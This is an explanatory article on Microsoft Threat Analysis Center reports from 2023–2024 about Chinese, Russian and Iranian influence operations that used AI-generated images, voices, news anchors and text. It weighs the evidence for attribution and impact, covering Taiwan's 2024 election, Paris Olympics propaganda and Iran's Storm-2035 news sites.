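# Microsoft Threat Analysis Center reports on state actors using AI for influence operations, 2023–2024

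## The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, its reports and its terms

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) tracks and reports on state influence operations, which are coordinated efforts by a state or its agents to shape what a foreign audience believes or does, often while hiding who is behind them. Between September 2023 and October 2024, MTAC published a series of reports on Chinese, Russian and Iranian operations, in which its analysts noted where these countries had used generative AI, software that produces images, voices, video or text on request. The period included Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024 and most of that year's American campaign. The analysts found that actors from all three countries had tried the technology but that the results had rarely reached a large audience, although many people feared at the time that convincing fake videos would mislead large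 numbers of voters.

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) grew out of Miburo, a research company that specialised in detecting foreign information operations and worked in 16 languages. Microsoft (2022) announced on June 14, 2022 that it would buy Miburo, and the deal closed on July 1. Miburo's founder, Clint Watts, came with the company and ran MTAC as general manager throughout the period of the reports. He had been an infantry officer, an FBI special agent and the executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, according to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Clint Watts*. The team appears there as the "Digital Threat Analysis Center", apparently an earlier name.

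Miburo's analysts joined Microsoft's Customer Security and Trust organisation, where they work closely with the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, which tracks state hackers. That group supplies technical signals and MTAC adds the political context, so MTAC's reports cover both stolen emails and fake videos. Microsoft describes the team's job as protecting the company, its customers and "democracies worldwide". Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities*, the post that announced the first of the published reports, explains that they are meant for policymakers, security staff and the public. MTAC also shares intelligence directly with democratic governments.

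### The reports

Nine reports contain most of the evidence on AI. The dates below come from Microsoft's list of Watts's blog posts and the reports' title pages.

- September 7, 2023: *Sophistication, scope, and scale*, on China and North Korea.
- November 8, 2023: *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence*, the first US election report.
- February 6, 2024: *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas*.
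- April 4, 2024: *Same targets, new playbooks*, the second East Asia report.
- April 17, 2024: *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election*, the second election report.
- June 2, 2024: *How Russia is trying to disrupt the 2024 Paris Olympic Games*.
- August 9, 2024: *Iran steps into the 2024 US election with cyber-enabled influence operations*, the third election report, which Microsoft announced on its blog a day earlier.
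- September 17, 2024: *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts*, the fourth election report.
- October 23, 2024: *Lead-up to Election Day 2024*, the fifth and last election report.

A report on Russia's war propaganda, dated December 7, 2023, is from the same period. The East Asia reports were half-yearly surveys that also covered espionage and cryptocurrency theft. The election reports were short updates on what the analysts had recently seen, not full catalogues of operations.

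Microsoft still uses the MTAC name in 2026, but the stand-alone reports seem to have stopped. In March 2026, Microsoft's page for the team described it in the present tense, but the newest report there was the one from October 2024. Watts's author page had no later post by July 2026. Microsoft (2025) covers some of the subject in the company's annual *Digital Defense Report*, in a section on how states abuse AI in influence operations.

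### Influence and interference

MTAC takes its election terms from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Microsoft's first election report uses two definitions from ODNI's 2021 assessment of the 2020 election. Election influence covers open and secret efforts by foreign governments, or by people acting for them, to affect an election directly or indirectly. The target may be a candidate, a party, the voters and their preferences, or the political process. Election interference is a "subset of election influence activities targeted at the technical aspects of the election", such as voter registration.

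Interference is a form of influence, and open propaganda on a state television channel counts as influence just as a secret network of fake accounts does. An Iranian operation in 2020 combined a breach of election systems with persuasion. Cotton Sandstorm, a group that works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, took voter details from a breached registration database and used them to make it falsely appear that someone had cast fraudulent ballots.

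By this definition, the AI-made pictures, voices and videos in the reports are influence, because they do not alter things such as voter rolls. Microsoft's headlines used the terms more loosely. The title of the blog post for the fourth election report includes "Russian election interference efforts", although much of that report concerns staged videos and social media channels. In November 2023, MTAC had predicted that the balance would shift from influence towards interference as the vote approached. Two weeks before Election Day, the closest thing to interference that Microsoft reported was from April, when Cotton Sandstorm scouted and lightly probed election-related websites in some swing states.

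### Actors and their names

In these reports, an "actor" is a pattern of activity rather than a person or a particular organisation. Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025) explains that analysts identify an actor when they see a set of activities that share techniques and infrastructure (accounts, websites, blogs) and push a consistent message at a specific audience. A private company under government contract is often behind the activity, because ministries tend to lack skills in audience analysis and online marketing.

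Microsoft names a newly identified cluster "Storm" plus a number. When its analysts know the cluster better, they give it a two-word name whose second word marks a family. Most families correspond to a country, such as Sandstorm for Iran, Blizzard for Russia and Sleet for North Korea. Flood groups influence actors of any nationality, including the Chinese actor Taizi Flood and the Russian actors Ruza Flood and Volga Flood. A cluster can keep its number even when Microsoft has linked it to a country. In October 2024, this was still the case for Storm-1516 and Storm-1679, both Russian, and Storm-2035, an Iranian network of websites that pose as American news outlets.

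Three important actors changed names during the series, which makes it easy to count one network twice. Microsoft called two of them Storm-1376 and Storm-1099 in April 2024, and Taizi Flood and Ruza Flood by September. The September report printed the old number beside the new name only for the third, Volga Flood. Readers can match the other two by the nicknames that outside researchers use for them.

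| Number | Later name | Common name | Whom MTAC links it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1376 | Taizi Flood | Spamouflage, also Dragonbridge | The Chinese Communist Party; from October 2024, more precisely, the Ministry of Public Security |
| Storm-1099 | Ruza Flood | Doppelganger | Russia's Presidential Administration, through the state organisation ANO Dialog |
| Storm-1841 | Volga Flood | Rybar | Former staff of Russia's defence ministry and of Yevgeny Prigozhin's media group, with some resources from the Presidential Administration |

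The attribution in the first row also became more specific. In April MTAC called Storm-1376 "CCP-linked", and six months later it tied the group to a particular ministry. MTAC did not explain in the October report what its analysts had learned in between.

### Attribution and confidence

Attribution is the judgement that a given state or group is behind an operation. Analysts usually tie a piece of content to a known actor first and then tie that actor to a state, and each step needs different evidence.

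The first step is mostly recognition, because actors repeat what works and the team rarely meets a new one. During the 2024 US campaign, according to Microsoft, analysts could be quite sure within minutes who had made a piece of content. That speed is useful in the last days before a vote, but relying on recognition also means that anyone who copies Storm-1516's habits closely enough will look like the group itself.

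MTAC explains some attributions much more fully than others, as two videos in the October 2024 report show. In one, a man posing as a park ranger claimed that Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, had killed a rhinoceros in Zambia. Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516, citing a YouTube channel that existed only for this upload, a website used in earlier Storm-1516 operations, and a correspondent of the Russian state outlet RT who passed the story on. In the other video, a man accused Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexual assault. MTAC attributed it to Storm-1516 with "moderate confidence" and noted signs of manipulation, adding that other researchers were unsure how much manipulation there was or of what type. The passage gives no specific reason for naming Storm-1516.

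"Moderate confidence" is a term from US intelligence practice. It generally means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks the corroboration needed for "high confidence". The term describes the strength of the evidence, not a percentage. The October report does not define the confidence levels, and most attributions in the series have no stated level.

The Chinese accounts that posed as American voters are an example of this. *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*, the Microsoft post that introduced the April 2024 East Asia report, states without qualification that they are affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. Such accounts, whose operators post under invented identities, are called sockpuppets. These posted almost exclusively about subjects that divide Americans, such as immigration, drug use and racial tension, and had recently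 begun to ask followers for their opinions. Microsoft's second election report includes screenshots of two of their posts, each with about 3,000 views. A real American partisan could have written either one, so linking them to Beijing requires other evidence, which neither the introductory post nor the election report provides.

Outside confirmation sometimes helps with the second step, linking an actor to a state. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice published material on Ruza Flood that described its backing by Russia's Presidential Administration and ANO Dialog's role. Microsoft added from its own observation that Dialog employees had created two of the network's outlets within two weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and judged that the teams who later ran them "almost certainly" worked at Dialog's direction. This is one of the firmer attributions in the series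 because two sources with different access identified the same organisation.

The same report makes a broader but weaker claim that orders came from the top of the Kremlin. MTAC based this on its observation that all Russian influence actors had turned on the Democratic candidate in the final 90 days of three successive presidential elections. The claim may well be right, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. In 2024 Joe Biden had just left the race, so every actor that had been attacking him needed a new target whether or not anyone gave an order.

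The election reports mostly provide screenshots, view counts, dates, and links to a handful of posts as evidence that readers can check. They do not include full lists of accounts or the technical data that connects accounts to operators. In April 2024 Microsoft mentioned at least 70 sets of Russian activity directed at the Ukraine debate, a log of incidents in which states had used generative AI, and a process for assessing that use. It did not list the 70, say how many incidents the log held, or describe the process. Withholding such details makes it harder for actors to learn how analysts found them and change their habits, but it also means that outsiders can check individual cases and not the totals.

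### Three kinds of fake

MTAC's April 2024 election report also sorted fakes by how much AI was used to make them. AI-generated content is made wholly or almost wholly by a model, like the synthetic videos of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky that were by then routine on social media. AI-enhanced content is authentic material altered with AI, such as real footage with a cloned voice laid over it. A simple forgery needs no AI. Typical examples are a false story under a real outlet's logo, a misleading edit, or a staged video with a hired actor playing a witness.

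A "deepfake" is synthetic video or audio in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. It can fall under either of the first two terms, because it can be generated from scratch or built on real footage. In October 2024 Microsoft used both "deepfake" and "AI-enhanced" for a single video of Harris, in which an artificial voice made her appear to sneer at the attempts on Donald Trump's life.

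The classification matters because MTAC's best-known conclusion, that simple forgeries usually spread further than AI fakes, compares the two categories. Some items could fit either one. If a language model wrote the script for a staged video, viewers would see a simple forgery, and analysts might have no way to tell that AI was involved. Items are classified as made without AI if its use leaves no trace in the finished product, which is most likely to happen with text.

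### Microsoft's own position

Microsoft sells generative AI, including its Copilot assistant for businesses and private users and AI tools for developers on its cloud service, Azure. It also sells security products. A finding that AI fakes do little damage is convenient for its AI business, and a warning that hostile states are getting better at making them is convenient for its security business. Microsoft therefore had a stake in the findings, although this does not show that any of them is wrong.

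On February 16, 2024, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, an agreement among technology companies including Microsoft. Two months later, Microsoft wrote that MTAC's work would support its commitments under the accord to detect and respond to deceptive deepfakes. MTAC had examined states' use of AI with the company's Responsible AI and AI for Good teams and with Democracy Forward, the team that led Microsoft's work on the accord. The analysts who judged how much harm generative AI was doing were therefore working with colleagues whose job was to see that Microsoft's own AI was used responsibly. The April and October election reports do not name the AI tool used to make any of the fakes they describe, so readers cannot tell from these reports whether any were made with a Microsoft product.

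## AI images, voices and news anchors in Chinese operations, and Taiwan's 2024 election

### Pictures for American audiences

The first AI content that MTAC described in Chinese operations was still images. From about March 2023, according to Microsoft's September 2023 report, some suspected Chinese accounts on Western social media posted images that appeared to come from diffusion models, a type of AI image generator. One showed the Statue of Liberty with too many fingers on her torch hand. Many of the images dealt with divisive subjects such as gun violence, or disparaged American politicians and national symbols. MTAC linked them to sockpuppet accounts whose operators posed as American voters on both the left and the right and replied to other users' comments.

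MTAC wrote that the pictures had drawn more engagement from authentic users than earlier Chinese visuals, and that people reposted them more often despite the extra fingers. CNN noted that Microsoft gave no specific metrics. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told CNN that such accusations were "full of prejudice and malicious speculation".

The engagement claim is hard to weigh because MTAC gave no figures. The earlier visuals were awkward drawings and collages of stock photos, so even a large relative increase could mean very few people. The accounts had also changed. Earlier Chinese networks used crude profiles with computer-generated names, while operators of the new accounts talked to their audience, which may have won them reposts regardless of the pictures. Share counts can also mislead. As an example of coordinated activity, the same report reproduces a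 post of a video calling on Taiwan's government to "surrender". The post had 10,000 shares and one comment. MTAC did not explain how it distinguished real users from the network's own accounts when it assessed engagement with the AI pictures.

In August 2023, Storm-1376 used AI pictures in a much larger campaign. Within days of deadly wildfires breaking out on the Hawaiian island of Maui, the network claimed that the US government had lit them to test a military "weather weapon". Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* reports that the text appeared in at least 31 languages on dozens of websites and platforms, often with AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses. The text carried the false story, and the pictures made the posts more eye-catching. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese operatives use AI to spread conspiratorial narratives about Hawaii wildfires* counts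 at least 85 fake accounts and blog posts. It adds that MTAC thought the network wanted to build an audience and find real accounts to engage with later. Neither source gives an audience figure.

Microsoft's announcement of the April 2024 report slightly overstates how many campaigns used AI. It lists a November 2023 train derailment in Kentucky among the subjects of Chinese AI-generated content, but the report's passage on the derailment describes conspiracy theories about a government cover-up and does not mention AI. The evidence is better for the campaign against Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, where MTAC found AI-generated memes from both covert accounts and Chinese government officials.

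### The Terry Gou letter and recording

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on January 13, 2024. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing wanted out of power, nominated Lai Ching-te, also known as William Lai. Hou You-yi ran for the Chinese Nationalist Party (KMT) and Ko Wen-je for the Taiwan People's Party. Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had run as an independent but withdrew in November 2023 and did not endorse anyone.

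Two days before the vote, an open letter under Gou's name spread on social media and messaging apps. Taipei Times (2024) reported that it backed Hou. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【假借冠名】網傳「台灣阿銘的公開信」* (2024) reported that Gou's spokesperson denied his office had issued the letter. Someone familiar with Gou's posts told the fact-checkers that he did not write in such a classical style. John Hsuan, the honorary vice chairman of the chipmaker United Microelectronics, then told reporters that the letter had passed through his hands. In press reports the fact-checkers cite, Hsuan said that as an old friend he had expressed what Gou wanted to say.

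The letter therefore seems to have come from inside Taiwan. Microsoft does not attribute it to China, but readers could easily take it for a Chinese forgery because Microsoft mentions it only in the passage on Storm-1376 and leaves out Hsuan.

On election day, Storm-1376 posted videos that used Gou's voice to endorse the same candidate. The network had apparently taken a domestic story and added a voice to it. According to Microsoft, YouTube acted against the videos before they reached many users. *【2024/1/15-2024/1/21】闢謠TOP10* (2024), the Taiwan FactCheck Center's review of election week, reports that the accounts sharing the recording on Facebook were mostly fake. A reader alerted the center before voting ended, but it only monitored the recording.

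Microsoft calls the voice "likely AI generated, as Gou made no such statement". The absence of such a statement shows that the recording is fake, but not how someone made it. An impressionist could have spoken the words, or an editor could have assembled them from real speeches. Taiwanese voters had already seen a deceptively edited video in November 2023, which cut the word "no" from Lai's remarks about cooperation between the two opposition parties, reversing their meaning. Four Taiwanese academics describe the case (Hung, Fu and colleagues, in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*) and add that parts of the voice may also have come from an AI model or other dubbing.

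Two other recordings from the campaign did undergo forensic examination. In August 2023, news organisations received 58 seconds of audio in which Ko seemed to attack Lai's trip to the United States. Experts consulted by a fact-checking organisation could not determine whether it was forged, but Taiwan's Investigation Bureau concluded nine days after it appeared that it was very probably a deepfake. In the other recording, from December, Lai seemed to call himself "immoral Lai" and list his own party's scandals. Li (2024) reports in *Seeing is not believing (part II)* that experts consulted by the Taiwan FactCheck Center determined that the voice was synthetic.

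Neither Microsoft nor the fact-checkers' review of election week mentions a test of this kind on the Gou recording. AI is still the most likely explanation, because Storm-1376 published many videos with synthetic voices that same month and a famous businessman's speeches provide plenty of material for cloning his voice. But this is inferred from the network's other activity, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim than MTAC's "likely".

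### Memes and synthetic news anchors

The network's AI memes about Lai had appeared in December 2023. They counted down the days left to remove the DPP from power, and some accused Lai of embezzling from the Forward-looking Infrastructure Development Program, a government investment scheme. Their captions used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan. The characters suggest that the author was on the mainland, and they gave Taiwanese readers an immediate reason to distrust the memes.

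Storm-1376 had used AI-generated news anchors since at least February 2023. By the winter, the anchors appeared more often, in videos about Taiwanese officials and unrest in Myanmar. MTAC wrote that technology companies outside the network had generated the anchors with CapCut, a video tool from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and Google documented the largest campaign with such presenters, which centered on "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that falsely accused Taiwan's outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) found at least 490 YouTube videos about it, all from January 4 to 10, before YouTube suspended the channels. Some showed signs of editing in CapCut. At least one used a presenter that the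 American company D-ID offers only to paying subscribers, and another seems to have come from an app by the Chinese company Mobvoi. Anyone could buy or download such tools, so their traces are weak evidence of who was behind a video. The tools let the network turn a text that few people would read into hundreds of clips. Li reports that the Taiwan FactCheck Center tried such software and found that a user could make a decent film in under thirty minutes.

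According to a caption in MTAC's April 2024 report, Storm-1376 created content in two campaigns and amplified several other pieces of AI content. The report does not state outright which two campaigns these were, and the verbs it uses for the network's role vary from item to item.

| Item | What Microsoft says Storm-1376 did | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Gou letter | Nothing | Unclear, but John Hsuan said that he had handled it |
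| Gou recording | "Posted" and "published" the videos | Probably Storm-1376, though Microsoft does not say who produced the voice |
| Countdown memes | "Promoted" them | Not stated; the characters suggest a mainland author |
| News anchors | "Made use of" them | Outside companies generated the presenters |

Other AI fakes in the campaign have no known author. In late December, a clip spread that seemed to show US congressman Rob Wittman endorsing Lai. Someone had laid a synthetic voice over a 2022 television interview about Ukraine. Li notes that the voice and lip movements were slightly off, but few Taiwanese knew Wittman well enough to notice.

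MTAC wrote that Taiwan's election was the first time it had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. The claim covers only what Microsoft observed, and it depends on attributing the content to a state. The Ko recording had appeared five months earlier in the same campaign, but Hung and colleagues do not attribute it to a state. MTAC apparently did not count the pictures posted by fake American voters either, perhaps because they addressed divisive subjects rather than a particular election.

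The Taiwan FactCheck Center compares the 2020 and 2024 races in *2024 年臺灣與美國總統大選的不實訊息觀察* (2025). It finds many of the same stories in both, including fear of war, distrust of the United States and rumours of vote-rigging, but large quantities of AI-made disinformation only in 2024.

### The effect on Taiwanese voters

In April 2024, MTAC judged that the impact of such content on audiences "remains low", although it "may prove effective down the line". The report gives no measurements to support this. Google provides some evidence of low impact, at least on YouTube. Storm-1376 posted thousands of videos and comments about the "secret history" in the days before the vote, and almost no real users engaged with them. This was the network's largest use of generative AI that Google had seen, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Thwarts Over 10,000 Attempts by Chinese Influence Operator*.

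Hung and colleagues, by contrast, write that the "secret history" spread rapidly among the public. Their paper draws on news reports, government documents and fact-checks. Google's account deserves more weight for YouTube because Google can see who watched and commented there. But that account cannot establish what happened on Facebook or in private chats on LINE, the messaging app that many Taiwanese use.

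The political scientist Austin Wang studied whether an altered version of one of Lai's campaign advertisements affected public opinion. The video used synthetic speech and lip movements to make Lai appear to admit to having an illegitimate child. Many accounts released it simultaneously on January 9, and hundreds of Facebook accounts and groups shared it. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), Wang found no significant effect on Taiwanese opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated Lai more negatively afterwards.

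This qualifies MTAC's verdict, since a fake can make opponents more hostile without changing the average voter's view. But the change is hard to attribute to the video alone. On January 7, an anonymous user had posted a forged DNA test about the same supposed child on a hacking forum. ASPI counted nearly 20,000 mentions of the rumour by fake accounts, more than 13,000 of them on the eve of the vote, and attributed the effort to a second network based in China. The rumour was in the mainstream press by January 9 and 10, so people who thought worse of Lai that week may never have seen the altered advertisement.

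The false material that spread most widely after the polls closed was made without AI. Citizens watching the count had filmed real mistakes and routine procedures, and others reposted the clips as proof of fraud. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, one political influencer combined more than 30 of the clips in a video that quickly passed a million views. These rumours were domestic, so they do not measure what China could achieve, but they show that ordinary footage with a false caption could get much more attention than the synthetic presenters.

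ASPI also judged that Chinese operations probably had minimal impact, but warned that their effectiveness was hard to assess. The election result doesn't show whether they worked. Lai won with 40 per cent of the vote, but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature, which ASPI thought had more to do with living costs and domestic policy than with propaganda.

Another ASPI finding is a reason not to generalise from the election. In late 2023, ASPI found a separate Chinese network of YouTube channels that used AI-generated voiceovers and presenters to argue, for example, that China was winning its technology war with the United States. The channels had attracted just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. View counts do not measure whether anyone changed their mind, but AI-made videos from China had clearly found a large audience when the channels had time to build one and no election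 was drawing attention to them.

### A dissident in Canada and the 2024 US campaign

In 2023, a Storm-1376 campaign against Canadian members of parliament included AI-enhanced videos in which a Chinese dissident living in Canada appeared to make inflammatory remarks about the Canadian government. Other accounts in the campaign harassed the politicians on their social media pages. Similar videos had already appeared to show the same man insulting religion. Such videos could harm him without reaching a large audience if a few politicians, neighbours or fellow activists believed them, so view counts do not measure the damage.

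The Chinese content with the widest reach in the 2024 US campaign may not have involved AI. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) describes Storm-1852, another actor linked to the Chinese Communist Party, whose short videos mocked President Biden as unfit for office. Some had hundreds of thousands of views, far more than the posts of Taizi Flood (formerly Storm-1376). MTAC still considered the overall scale small.

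Microsoft explained a month later how Storm-1852 had built its audience. Its accounts, most of which posed as conservative Trump voters, replied to comments, ran polls and joined "follow trains", in which users agree to follow one another. After the first attempt on Trump's life, they reposted commentators who blamed Democrats, and within four to five hours they released their own videos, edited from news footage. Microsoft did not say in either report that Storm-1852 used AI. In the introduction to the August report, it mentioned a Chinese actor that had used generative AI with "limited to no impact", but it did not identify that actor or give an example in the section on China.

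Taizi Flood kept to mass posting. In late September 2024, it began a campaign against Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and a longtime critic of Beijing, and then promoted her Democratic opponent. The accounts tagged celebrities, politicians and news outlets, but Microsoft found virtually no authentic engagement. Taizi Flood's posts about Barry Moore, a congressman from Alabama, many of them antisemitic, did get responses from real users. MTAC mentions no AI in either case, so Storm-1852's lead over Taizi Flood is evidence for the value of cultivating an audience, but not for or against the value of synthetic media.

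### Operations against Taiwan since the election

Deepfakes of Taiwanese politicians have become much more common since then. The Taiwan FactCheck Center reports that Chinese video platforms have carried large numbers of them since October 2024, typically real footage with altered lips and a cloned voice. In one, You Si-kun, a former speaker of the legislature, appears to berate the legislator Wang Yi-chuan. The fact-checkers traced the footage to an interview from May 2023, more than a year before Wang took his seat, and a detection tool also gave a high probability that the video was a deepfake. Unlike with the Gou recording, there is evidence both that this video is false and that it was made with AI.

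AI-written text is harder to document, but Jao (2026) reports one case in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*. Wang's research team found part of a prompt accidentally left in a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The prompt asked for a version for Taiwanese readers, in traditional characters and no longer than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the post's editing history. The instruction about characters would have prevented the error that gave away the 2023 memes about Lai.

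The find proves that someone used AI to tailor an article to Taiwan, but it does not show how many articles were produced this way or who ordered them. Some operators still work without AI. In March 2026, Meta reported that it had disrupted a network from China that ran pro-Beijing Facebook pages for Taiwanese audiences, disguised its location with Taiwanese internet addresses and spent about $15,000 on advertising. Jao notes that the network appears to have relied on manual coordination.

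## AI voices, video and text in Russian and Iranian operations

### The film "Olympics Has Fallen"

In the summer of 2023, Telegram channels that normally carried pro-Kremlin material began promoting "Olympics Has Fallen", a feature-length film by Storm-1679, a Russian influence actor known for videos that imitate news outlets. The title was a play on that of the American action film "Olympus Has Fallen". A QR code led users to a Telegram channel where they could watch the film. The narrator sounded like the actor Tom Cruise, who had no part in it, and read a rambling script that disparaged the leaders of the International Olympic Committee. According to Microsoft's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024), further analysis confirmed that the voice was AI-generated.

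The film's makers also copied Netflix's opening sequence and branding, invented five-star reviews from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC, and added computer-generated special effects. MTAC thought they had spent considerable time on the film and shown more skill than most influence actors. Because much of the deception was ordinary forgery, the film's success or failure cannot be attributed to the cloned voice alone.

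Storm-1679 tricked American stars into recording short messages through Cameo, a website where customers pay for personalised videos, and edited the recordings into anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Some of the edited clips advertised the film and included a QR code for its channel, as if the stars were endorsing it. MTAC describes deceptive editing but does not mention AI, and the faces and voices appear to have been genuine.

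Over the following year the group turned to short videos meant to frighten people away from the Paris Games. A fake Euronews clip claimed that Parisians were buying property insurance because they expected terrorism, and a fake France 24 clip claimed that ticket holders had returned 24 per cent of tickets. Other videos posed as press releases from the CIA and the DGSI, the French domestic intelligence service, telling people to stay away. Accounts linked to the group also posted pictures of graffiti in Paris that threatened Israelis. MTAC found no independent confirmation that the graffiti existed and thought the images were "likely digitally generated", which could mean they were made with an AI model or with ordinary image editing.

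In August 2024, Microsoft wrote that Storm-1679 had repeatedly used generative AI in its campaigns "to little effect". The Olympics report offers little evidence for that claim. It gives no audience figures for the film or the later videos, and the only item it definitely identifies as AI-made is the Cruise voice. It documents an official response to only one video, which appeared in November 2023 and posed as a threat from the Grey Wolves, a Turkish ultranationalist organisation. The video confused many users before the Israeli Olympic Committee responded. Pro-Russian bots promoted it heavily, but MTAC lacked the evidence to attribute it to a specific actor and did not mention AI.

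### "Hold the Line"

In January and February 2024, Volga Flood, the group behind the Rybar brand, created accounts on Telegram and X under the name "TEXASvsUSA". The accounts posted inflammatory news, called for mobilisation and violence, and offered users money for content. They also posted "Hold the Line", a 30-second AI-generated video in which a horde of immigrant zombies gathers at the southern US border.

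Viewers were unlikely to mistake the video's zombies for real footage. The video resembles a political cartoon, so its effect would depend on whether it stirred up people who already feared immigration. Microsoft did not publish a view count, but it wrote that a Russian actor in the August report had used generative AI with little or no impact. That actor was probably Volga Flood, because the report's Russian section mentions AI only in connection with "Hold the Line".

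A month later, Microsoft reported that Volga Flood had staff for regional analysis, illustration, mapping and foreign languages, and was among the leading Russian actors using AI to produce more than such teams could on their own. MTAC gave no examples, so it is unclear whether Volga Flood used AI to make pictures, translate posts or do something else.

### An AI news anchor on streaming television

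In early December 2023, a fake news bulletin interrupted streaming television in the United Arab Emirates, the UK and Canada. An apparently AI-generated anchor presented what the bulletin claimed were images of Palestinians injured or killed by Israeli forces. Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* calls this the first Iranian influence operation the company had detected in which AI was a key part of the message.

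MTAC attributed the operation to Cotton Sandstorm, which was using the name "For Humanity". According to Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas*, the group published videos on Telegram that showed it breaking into three streaming services. News outlets and viewers in all three countries reported interruptions that matched the group's claims, including interruptions to BBC programming. The videos alone would be weak evidence, because Iranian groups often exaggerated their attacks in those months.

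The intrusion put the bulletin in front of people who were already watching those channels, so a human presenter would have reached the same viewers. The synthetic anchor may have made the bulletin look more like real news, and it saved the group from putting a person on screen. Storm-1376's AI presenters, by contrast, had to attract viewers on YouTube and mostly failed before the Taiwanese election. Microsoft did not estimate how many people saw the Iranian bulletin or say how they reacted.

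It is unclear whether this was a "first", because Microsoft does not define "key component". Iranian actors had used AI-generated images and videos since the war between Israel and Hamas began in October. In one operation, "Tears of War", a group that MTAC tracks as Storm-1364 posed as Israeli activists. According to Israeli press reports, it persuaded real Israelis to hang banners in their neighbourhoods calling for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's removal, with a picture of him that was probably AI-generated.

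### Storm-2035's articles and comments

Storm-2035, the Iranian network of fake American news sites, used AI mainly to write text. In August 2024 MTAC described four of the sites, which were aimed at readers on opposite sides of politics. Nio Thinker published long, sarcastic articles for liberals, one of which called Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur". Savannah Time claimed to be a trusted source of conservative news in Savannah, Georgia. A third site, EvenPolitics, published about ten articles a week. The four were part of a campaign that had run since at least 2020, with over a dozen sites in English, French, Spanish and Arabic.

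MTAC found signs of AI in the web pages' source code and in the articles. The operators were probably using search-optimisation plugins and other generative tools to write titles and keywords and to reword articles stolen from American publications. Rewording hid the original source, and the keywords were meant to attract readers from search engines. MTAC had not seen significant promotion of the sites on social media, but thought this might begin closer to the election. The articles may still have drawn readers through search, but MTAC gave no figures for visits.

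A week later, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that belonged to the same operation. Its investigators had used Microsoft's information, but they could also see what the operators had asked the model to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) lists five websites, including the three named above, for which the operators generated long articles. They also generated short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. For some comments, they had ChatGPT rewrite other users' posts. They mixed in posts about fashion and beauty, perhaps to seem authentic or to gain followers.

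Most of the social media posts OpenAI identified had few or no likes, shares or comments, and the company found no sign that people were sharing the articles there. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation has spread. Category 2 means an operation is active on several platforms but there is no evidence of real people picking up its content. OpenAI's evidence about social media is stronger than MTAC's because OpenAI could match generated text to published posts. It does not cover search traffic or anything the operators wrote with another company's model.

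The operators tried to use their exposure to their advantage. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), a follow-up published in October, reports that one user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's attention proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online.

The network returned in 2025 on a smaller scale. Its operators wrote prompts in Persian and usually asked for about a dozen posts at a time. Accounts posing as residents of the US, the UK, Ireland and Venezuela then published the posts on X. One account that normally posted in English about Scotland posted in Spanish about Gaza, apparently by mistake. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), a typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI now placed the operation in Category 1, the lowest level.

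### AI as the message and AI as a means of production

The Cruise voice, the news anchor and the zombies were AI content that the audience was supposed to notice and respond to. Storm-2035 and, in its daily work, Volga Flood used AI to do tasks that writers, translators or illustrators could have done more slowly. The two uses can overlap, as with the anchor, who delivered the message and also replaced a human presenter.

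If few people watch a film with a cloned voice, the voice has failed to attract them, but AI may still have served its purpose in a reworded article that few people read, because the operators wanted to produce it with less labour. MTAC's comments on impact mostly concern what audiences saw and do not measure how much labour the operators saved. Saving labour does not in itself persuade anyone, however, and Storm-2035 seems to have used AI mainly to produce posts that hardly anyone noticed.

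Later research suggests that production became the more important use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the actors the company had banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. In one operation, probably from Russia, the operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models, so no single AI company would see the whole operation.

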